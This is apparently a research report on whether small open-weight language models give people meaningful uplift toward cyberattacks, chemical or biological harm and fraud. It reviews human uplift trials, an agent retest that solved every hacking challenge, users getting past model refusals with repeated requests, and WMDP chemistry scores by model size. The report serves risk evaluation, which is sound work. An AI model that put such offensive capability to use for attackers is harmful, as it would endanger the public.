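# How Large an Open AI Model Must Be Before It Helps People Do Harm

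## What counts as a small model, and what counts as uplift

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. What it learns in training is stored as numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Most people use these models through a website or app, and the model runs on the provider's computers. Some developers publish the parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it. The smaller of these open-weight models run on an ordinary laptop.

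Governments and researchers worry that language models could help people carry out cyberattacks, chemical attacks, harassment or fraud. Open weights add to this worry. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to run locally, no way to withdraw a model after release, and weak monitoring. The last two matter most for misuse. A company that hosts a model can look for patterns of abuse, close an account or change the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it on their own computers or recall their copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access after release. Hosting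 sites can take a model down, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a significant barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere.

A model's size matters because it determines who can run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. A model that runs on a laptop has no such barrier. If anything limits the harm it does, it is probably the model's limited ability to help.

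### Total and active parameters

In this report, a small model has fewer than 10 billion parameters in total. At roughly that size, a compressed model still leaves memory to spare on an ordinary laptop. Any such cutoff is a convention. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) sets it at 30 billion because models up to that size increasingly fit on low-cost hardware. Regulators tend to look instead at the computation used in training.

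The memory sum is short. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 16 bits, a common precision for released models, 8 billion parameters take 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 GB. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits the same model takes 4 GB. Real files are a little larger because common methods keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose file was 4.21 GB, where a flat 4 bits would give 3.45 GB. The program also needs memory for the text it is processing.

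A dense model uses every parameter for every word fragment. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each fragment. In gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, each such layer has 32 experts and the router picks four. The model has 20.9 billion parameters in total but uses only 3.6 billion for each fragment. Those 3.6 billion are its active parameters, a figure that became widely known through tests of whether models can find software vulnerabilities.

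It would be a mistake to class this as a small model with 3.6 billion parameters. Nobody can tell in advance which experts the next token will need, so all 20.9 billion parameters have to be in memory. OpenAI stores the experts' 19.1 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, which takes 10.2 GB. The other 1.8 billion, at 16 bits each, add 3.6 GB. The total of 13.8 GB matches the size of the published file to within rounding, and OpenAI gives 16 GB as the minimum memory needed to run the model. A dense model with 3.6 billion parameters at 4 bits each would need less than 2 GB.

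| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 GB |
| The same, quantized | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 GB |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 | 1.3 | about 4.9 | 4.2 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 3.6 | 4.25 for experts | 13.7 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 5.1 | 4.25 for experts | 65 GB |

Memory is one reason to count total parameters, and knowledge is probably another. The two gpt-oss models have similar numbers of active parameters but differ more than fivefold in total. They score almost the same on competition mathematics, but on graduate-level science questions, without tools, the smaller model gets 71.5% and the larger 80.1%. OpenAI attributes this gap to size. Two models are thin evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if facts are stored across all of a model's parameters, including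 those it isn't using at a given moment.

Speed follows the active parameter count more closely, but only in part. On a laptop, Alfarizy and colleagues got about 115 word fragments a second from OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 1.3 billion active parameters, compared with 127 from a dense model of 1 billion and 88 from one of 1.5 billion. On a small developer board with 8 GB of memory, OLMoE was 31% slower than the 1-billion model and filled the memory completely. The gap was wider on a system processing a batch of 256 questions, where *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 4,618 fragments a second for a model with about 3 of its 30 billion parameters active and 12,767 for a dense model of 4 billion. For one person using a laptop with enough memory, gpt-oss-20b should still run about as fast as a small model, although it isn't one.

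### Uplift and its baseline

A model can produce alarming text without helping anybody, because the reader might have managed just as well without it. Uplift is the difference the model makes:

uplift = P(success with the model and baseline tools) − P(success with baseline tools alone)

Here P is the probability that a given kind of person succeeds at a given task, and the baseline is whatever that person would otherwise use. The same subtraction also measures uplift in speed or in the quality of the result. The cleanest way to estimate uplift is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns who gets the model.

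In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model. Some of the model-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

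Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for how much one model version improves on another. Only comparing people with and without a model can show whether it helps someone do harm. Uplift can also be negative, since bad advice can lower a person's chances of success.

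Uplift here is the difference between two success rates, because their ratio doesn't show how many more attempts succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 untrained people succeed at a difficult piece of chemistry with a search engine, and 5 in 1,000 succeed with a search engine and a model. The ratio is five, and the uplift is 0.4 percentage points, or four more successes per 1,000 attempts. Now suppose that 40% of people can write a convincing fraudulent email from a template, and 60% can with a model. The ratio is only 1.5, but the uplift is 20 percentage points, or 200 more successes per 1,000 attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

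The difference alone does not show which case is worse. Four chemical attacks could easily do more harm than 200 emails, so severity has to be assessed separately. A small difference is also hard to detect. If the invented chemistry figures were accurate, a trial with 100 people in each group would more likely than not record no success in either group, and a careless reader would take that as proof of safety.

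Uplift also depends on who the person is. An expert may gain nothing from a model that greatly helps a beginner, while a complete beginner may be unable to use the help at all. Gupta and colleagues therefore required their chemistry participants to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and excluded anyone with a chemistry degree. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should fix their assumptions about the attacker before testing begins, and proposes six attributes to specify, including technical skill, money and time. If evaluators don't specify them, two studies of the same model can disagree merely because the evaluators assumed different attackers.

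The right baseline varies with the harm. In chemistry the natural baseline is a search engine, which Gupta and colleagues gave their control group, because much of the relevant knowledge is public. For hacking, a search engine is too weak a baseline because attackers have long had software that does part of the work. Kapoor and colleagues name fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free framework for testing a system's defences. A model that only matches such tools adds little. For fraud, the baseline is a template that thousands of criminals already share, or a person hired to write. Comparing a model's scam letter with a blank page would greatly overstate the uplift.

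*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that participants in the control group may secretly use a model, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. This gets harder to prevent as people use AI for more tasks.

### Marginal risk, and how small additions accumulate

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds for society beyond what existing models and tools already pose, whereas uplift concerns an individual person. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk: naming the threat and the attacker, establishing the existing risk, establishing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily defences could adapt, and stating the uncertainties. They checked seven published misuse studies and found the analysis incomplete in six.

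Their two worked cases reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because image models let people who lacked the skill to use Photoshop, the existing tool, produce the same results. Those judgements date from early 2024, and the one about software flaws in particular needs checking against much stronger models. But the method still shows why a single judgement about open models cannot cover every harm.

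*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' safety policies also refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. This reasoning has some force, because one company's restraint may change little if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over many releases into a large one, even when each looks acceptable by itself. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, the chance goes up by five points without any single release causing alarm. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest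 models already available and so rises as riskier ones are released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the result a slippery slope.

For small models, the choice of baseline largely determines how much uplift we find. A model of 8 billion parameters offers an attacker little except privacy compared with a hosted frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Compared with a larger open model, its advantage is that it can run on a weaker machine. It might offer a good deal compared with a search engine and a template. The accumulation objection is a strong reason to make that last comparison the main one, and to treat whether one more release matters as a separate question.

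### What would make a gain meaningful

Safety policies describe uplift with adjectives such as "material", "substantial" and "meaningful", and studies that seem to disagree often use different ones. Three interpretations of uplift cover most of the evidence.

The most modest definition of uplift is a measurable gain over the baseline. Gupta and colleagues call uplift material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The second condition is needed because even a trivial effect will be statistically significant in a large enough trial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* likewise defines "substantial" as more than detectable, without saying how much more.

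A stricter definition counts uplift only when a novice completes a task they would otherwise have failed. This suits chemistry, where one success could be catastrophic and a better-written plan that still fails harms nobody. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes such a yes-or-no measure for a low-skilled person working alone, but argues against relying on it because measuring success at several points in the procedure gives evaluators more information, including where people get stuck. That is good advice for designing a trial, though it makes partial progress easy to mistake for the ability to complete the whole task.

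Neither reading captures a gain in the number of attacks one person can run. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) comes closest, because it looks for bottlenecks where new abilities would affect how attacks are carried out and how far they scale. Fraud shows why this gain should be measured separately. Suppose a swindler writes 50 personal letters by hand and fools 3% of the recipients, or one or two people. A template sent to 5,000 people might fool 0.2%, or ten. A model that writes 5,000 personal letters and fools 2% finds 100 victims. Each of the model's letters is less likely to succeed than one written by hand, so a trial that compared single letters would report negative uplift even though the number of victims rose from one or two to 100.

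Small models plausibly matter most on this last reading, since running one costs little more than electricity. Puri estimated the computing needs of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on historical cases, and found that consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them. Ten older data-centre chips, worth a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, exceeded even the upper estimates. Puri simulated only the workload and did not test whether the output would fool anyone. Puri also grants that it is not yet fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to make such campaigns succeed.

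## Trials that compare people with and without a model

Researchers have compared how well people do with and without a model at hacking, laboratory biology, and writing plans for chemical and biological attacks. Almost every trial used a very large model, usually a frontier model running on its developer's computers. Estimates of how much small models help therefore have to rely on those results.

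### Hacking with chatbots and with agents

RAND ran one of these trials for the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half were randomly assigned to use AI tools and the other half to work without them. The participants ranged from novices to people with some technical background, and none were expert attackers. They had eight hours for exercises in attacking networks, exploiting operating systems and finding flaws in software. The AI group's chatbots included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

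The exercises made up three complete attack chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI access, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. As a rough calculation with assumed figures, if half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each arm, and around 40% of them succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way, which is larger than the 18-point gain. A gain of that size would matter a great deal if it were real, but it is hard to distinguish from no effect in a trial this small.

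The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people enough basic skill or motivation to start, and helped less after that. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Those figures are not statistically significant either, and they cover only people who finished, so those with AI may have differed in ability from those without.

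Meta had run a smaller trial two years earlier with Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 31 experienced hackers and 31 novices, all Meta volunteers, attempted one challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group improved significantly. Because everyone used the model on the second challenge, practice should have made the model seem more helpful than it was, unless that challenge was harder than it looked. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which also reports the trial, found marginal benefits for novices and warns that success rates varied so much that the design could detect only large effects.

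Chatbots may have helped so little partly because people have to know what to ask. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied an in-person hacking competition and found that experts wrote prompts with a lot of technical detail, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failed tasks.

An agent removes much of that difficulty. It is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, read the results and decide on the next step without waiting for a person. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total fees. The researchers used simple prompts that drew on no real hacking knowledge,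 and stepped in only when a process hung.

This retest had no human participants or control group, so it showed what the agents can do by themselves and did not measure uplift in the strict sense. But on a chain that almost nobody could finish in eight hours, a novice who can install and start the program would go from a success rate near zero to one near 100%. The main doubt is whether the challenges resemble real targets, since they were passive systems with known weaknesses and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders. They also saw one model save time by exploiting the progress that a different model had left behind on a target. Despite these limits, the retest made the earlier null result out of date within months, at least for people with access to a frontier agent.

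Evidence on novices who work with agents is still limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied a novice using an agentic hacking framework and found signs of faster progress. It compared the novice's performance with that of people who had attempted a national competition, which can't replace a comparison with similar novices without AI.

### Laboratory biology

AI agents cannot yet do laboratory work such as pipetting for a novice, so laboratory trials test whether a model helps people do it themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, from the research nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants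 could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, where staff gave them goals but no protocols.

The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked and 77 to use the internet plus the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used materials that pose little danger. The main outcome, chosen before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

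| Task | With models | Internet alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4 points |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | +14 points |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | −2 points |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 points |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% | +3 points |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. It is tempting to read this as proof that the models were useless, and a confidence interval shows why that would be wrong. Such an interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The standard approximation runs:

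difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

95% interval = −0.014 ± 1.96 × 0.038 ≈ −0.09 to +0.06

The result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6. A method better suited to such small counts gives a range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. A 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate, and if the harm were catastrophic, six more successes per hundred determined novices would be very serious. Detecting a 6-point gain four times out of five would take about 375 people in each arm, roughly five times as many as Active Site had.

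The trial rules out the large effects people had expected. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Gains of 15 or 20 points are far outside the interval.

Results on the separate tasks suggest a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at it with models against 63% without, a significant difference. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than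 the main outcome. As in the RAND trial, the models most clearly helped people get started.

The table also shows how a group can do better on most tasks but no better overall. Completing the core sequence required assembling the DNA, and the models did not help with that step. They often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

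*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Participants did a routine three-day exercise in which they made bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the o1 group had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the control group, but it describes only one additional success, which would make two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to narrow any gap. The observers' findings are more useful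 than these counts.

### Why computer tasks and bench work disagree

A study by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio seems to contradict the laboratory trials, though it used similar models at about the same time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding or design task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

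Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also scored higher than experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, and all participants knew whether they had a model, but these and the study's other flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

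The better explanation is that a person can give a question to a model and copy out the answer. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes lowered the score. So the study largely measured how much of the model's knowledge reached the user's answers. That is real uplift for someone who needs an answer, but it is weak evidence of whether they can carry out the work.

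Laboratory work requires skills that are hard for a novice to learn from text, such as keeping cells sterile or judging by eye whether they are healthy. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could use video repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model did not make that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Novices also often cannot tell when an answer is wrong, and following a wrong answer in a laboratory may waste days.

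The number of steps in a task also affects what a trial can detect. If a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A model that raises the chance on one step to 80% raises the overall chance only to about 10%. A question test would record the 20-point gain on that step, but a laboratory trial would almost certainly miss the overall gain of less than 3 points. Both results would be correct, so scores on question tests across model sizes need a separate discussion.

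Motivation may also account for some of the low success rates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that incentives can greatly change participants' performance. Active Site paid people by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. A determined attacker might have worked harder, with or without a model.

### Chemistry

Two published trials cover chemical attacks, and in both the participants only wrote plans. Meta's Llama 3 trial put people with either no formal training or a moderate amount into teams of two and gave each team six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Control teams had the internet. The others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Experts then graded the plans for accuracy, detail and likely success. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports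 no significant uplift overall, for either the 70-billion-parameter or the 405-billion-parameter model, or for chemistry alone. It does not give the number of teams or their scores, so readers outside Meta cannot work out how large an effect the trial might have missed.

Gupta and colleagues, who overall found uplift only in the radiological domain, tested a then-unreleased frontier model with 137 people in their chemical arm. Of these, 47 planned with a search engine for a six-hour day, and 45 planned with the model. The other 45 used the search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model over four hours on a second day. The experts who graded the plans did not know which people had used the model.

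A result counted as material uplift only if the model-assisted plans scored significantly higher on the same measure, by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people started from scratch and when they revised. No chemical measure met that test, but the test is strict, and a model could fail it while still helping somewhat. The chemical arm came closest on the practical, non-scientific side of the revised plans, where the gain almost reached the threshold. That gain is hard to attribute to the model, because no group revised its plans without one, and four more hours of work might have improved the plans anyway.

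The grades also show that good instructions don't always make a workable plan. Experts judged 69% of the model's chemical instruction to be as good as an expert's or better. Yet the technical graders gave model-assisted plans an average chance of only 11% of getting as far as releasing the agent, whereas about 55% of real chemical plots on record did. The graders' estimates are rough guesses based on reading a document. They also put the chance of mass casualties at 11%, as if every release would cause them, while historically about 3% of plots did.

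No public trial has compared people doing chemical work with and without a model. The evidence from biology suggests that such a trial would find less uplift than a planning exercise does, but chemistry has its own manual skills and sources of error, and nobody has measured how much a chatbot helps with them.

### Open weights, but not small ones

Apart from Meta's trials, human tests of open-weight models are rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one by the American company Reflection. The company tested whether Beam, its first open-weight model, would give novices more help towards a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. They could use only their assigned model. An expert marked the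 plans against 14 criteria.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Almost all of that gap came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average falls to about 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. Reflection acknowledges the outlier and the tiny sample, and concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

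The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group with only a search engine. It compared two open models, which gives evidence about marginal risk but not about uplift. Seventeen of the twenty scores were zero, which suggests that most novices make no progress in five hours with either model. The score of 56 suggests that an occasional novice might make some, and the risk of rare but catastrophic harm depends mainly on those few people.

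Beam is also a large model, with 501 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up about 250 GB, some sixty times as much as those of an 8-billion-parameter model. The two Llama 3 models that Meta tested on people had 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta also released an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but did not include it in these trials.

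No public trial has compared how well people do at hacking, chemistry or biology when one group has a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters and another has only its usual tools. The closest is a 2023 classroom exercise described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. One of the four chatbots was FreedomGPT, but the paper does not give its size. The exercise had no internet-only group, so it cannot show whether any of the chatbots helped the students more than the internet alone would have.

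### From frontier trials to small models

Without direct evidence, people often argue that because the best chatbots of 2025 gave little uplift, a less capable small model gives even less. This is a reasonable starting point. In an overview of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial, mainly in biology, in which access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied novices' scores by 2.53 and access to the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied them by 1.70. With only eight to ten people in each group, the trial is weak evidence, but it is consistent with less capable models giving less uplift. In laboratory work, a small model could even reduce its user's chances of success. Frontier models already misled novices on DNA assembly, and a model that makes more mistakes would presumably do so more often.

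The trials can suggest an upper limit on how much a smaller model helps. "Little uplift" in these trials means that the researchers did not detect any, and the Active Site result does not rule out a gain of about 6 points. If a small model helps no more than the models in that trial did, its uplift on the same tasks is probably below 6 points, but the trial does not show that it is zero.

The argument also assumes that the frontier models gave their best help, but in the RAND trial they often refused. Half of the people with AI met a refusal at some point, and roughly one in five needed three or more follow-up requests. A person who runs an open model at home faces no provider's filter and can alter the model, so a weaker model that always answers might be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. How much this matters probably depends on the field. In biology, refusals seem to matter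 little. Active Site had the safety classifiers off and still found no overall gain, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. In hacking, nobody has separated the effect of refusals from the limits of the chatbots.

If novices use only part of what a strong model can do, switching to a somewhat weaker one may reduce their performance less than a comparison of test scores suggests. In the laboratory trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture, and novices in the Scale AI study did worse than the models they were using. In such cases the user is the limiting factor. People with some training know what to ask and can catch a bad answer, so a small model's errors would hinder them less than a complete beginner, but most of these trials deliberately excluded them.

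Agents weaken the argument most. Its first premise was that frontier models give little help with hacking, and the retest of the RAND challenges showed that this is no longer true. Once a frontier agent can solve every challenge, its result puts no useful limit on smaller models, and a small agent might solve all of them or none. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm placed Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth out of 18 models in a hacking test, but that the model rivalled the winner once the firm connected it to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task. A model's performance by itself can therefore be a poor guide to what it does as part of a system. Sonnet 5 is a hosted model and not a small one, though, so the result doesn't show that tools can make a model of 8 billion parameters good at hacking.

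A remaining problem is that the argument compares small and large models of the same age, but someone choosing a small model today can pick one much newer than the models in the trials. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models of all sizes are about 5.7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, and small models presumably trail further. Meta's 2024 trials, which found no significant uplift, are fair evidence about a small model released in 2026 if it only matches Llama 3 405B as a chatbot, but they aren't useful evidence if it can work as an agent at anything like the level of the models in RAND's retest.

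The argument is therefore most convincing for laboratory work, where even strong models added little and a weak one has more ways to mislead. It is much less convincing for hacking. It hardly applies to fraud and harassment, because these trials tested whether people could complete difficult tasks, and writing a persuasive message is easy. The missing evidence on hacking should be easy to get. RAND already has a set of challenges, results from people who attempted them without AI, and a record of what frontier agents can do. An agent built on a model of 8 billion parameters could attempt the same challenges on a laptop, though slowly.

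## Chemistry and biology question tests across model sizes

The trials with human participants left out small models, but question tests have included them. In these tests, researchers give a model a fixed list of questions and count the right answers. The tests are cheap enough to run on models of every size, so much of what is known about small models and chemical or biological weapons comes from them.

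### How a hazard test works

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used test made up of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Most later studies use a version with 3,668 questions, including 408 on chemistry and 1,273 on biology.

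Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attack might proceed, then wrote questions that an attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers tested closely related knowledge instead, such as a neighbouring topic or one component of a larger task, and dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive.

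A WMDP score is therefore an indirect measure. To check whether it reflects knowledge too sensitive to publish, Li and colleagues tested two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, on the public biology questions and on 122 others they had withheld. Each model scored about the same on both sets. This supports using the biology score as an indirect measure, but the check did not cover chemistry.

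Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing and guesses will get about 25% right. A simple correction removes the lucky guesses. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, which gives k = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

Corrected for guessing, a score of 53% would mean that the model can answer about 37% of the questions without guessing. This estimate is rough because a model that can rule out two of the options is more likely to guess correctly. With 408 questions, random guessing would score between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time, and a score near 54% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

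Researchers often compare these scores with those of human experts. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses expert scores of 43.3% for chemistry and 60.5% for biology. Each figure comes from only two specialists, who worked without reference material. An attacker can look things up, so beating the experts' scores does not show that a model offers an attacker more than a search engine does.

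### Chemistry scores by size

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in mid-2025, three of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) added four models built for scientific work: SciGLM, Darwin, FORGE-L and Galactica. The score for Beam comes from Reflection. Some models were tested again, with either time to reason before answering or two example questions with answers.

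| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Chemistry score | Score with an aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGLM | 2024 | 6 | 38.7% | 43.4% (examples) |
| Darwin 1.5 | 2024 | 7 | 16.0% | 27.0% (examples) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 7 | 53.7% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 | 53.2% | |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 8 | 54.7% | 61.8% (reasoning) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 24 | 65.0% | |
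| FORGE-L | 2023 | 25.6 | 13.1% | 24.2% (examples) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | September 2024 | 32 | 59.8% | |
| Qwen 3 32B | April 2025 | 32 | 60.3% | 67.2% (reasoning) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 | 65.7% | |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | September 2024 | 72 | 64.5% | |
| Galactica | 2022 | 120 | 44.9% | 40.8% (examples) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 69.4% | |
| Beam | November 2026 | 501 | 62.4% | |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | 685 | 77.2% | |

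Every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested, including the smallest, scored above the chemistry experts' 43.3%. The lab concludes that hazardous chemical knowledge could be readily accessible across model families and sizes. The scores support the claim that small general-purpose models contain much of the relevant chemical knowledge, but they don't show that size is unimportant.

Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size best, because their developers train them in similar ways. Llama 3.1 gains 16 points between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 gains 11 between 7 billion and 72 billion. A tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly 9 to 11 points in both families and in Qwen 3. Corrected for guessing, the smallest Llama model scores about 38% and the largest about 59%. The research organisation FAR.AI, which tested models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion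 parameters, also found that dangerous capability rises with size.

Scores can differ as much between model families as between model sizes. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, scores about the same as models with 70 billion. Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific literature in 2022, has fifteen times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but scores lower. The general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all score above 50%, while Darwin, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on six million materials science papers, scores no better than chance even when given examples.

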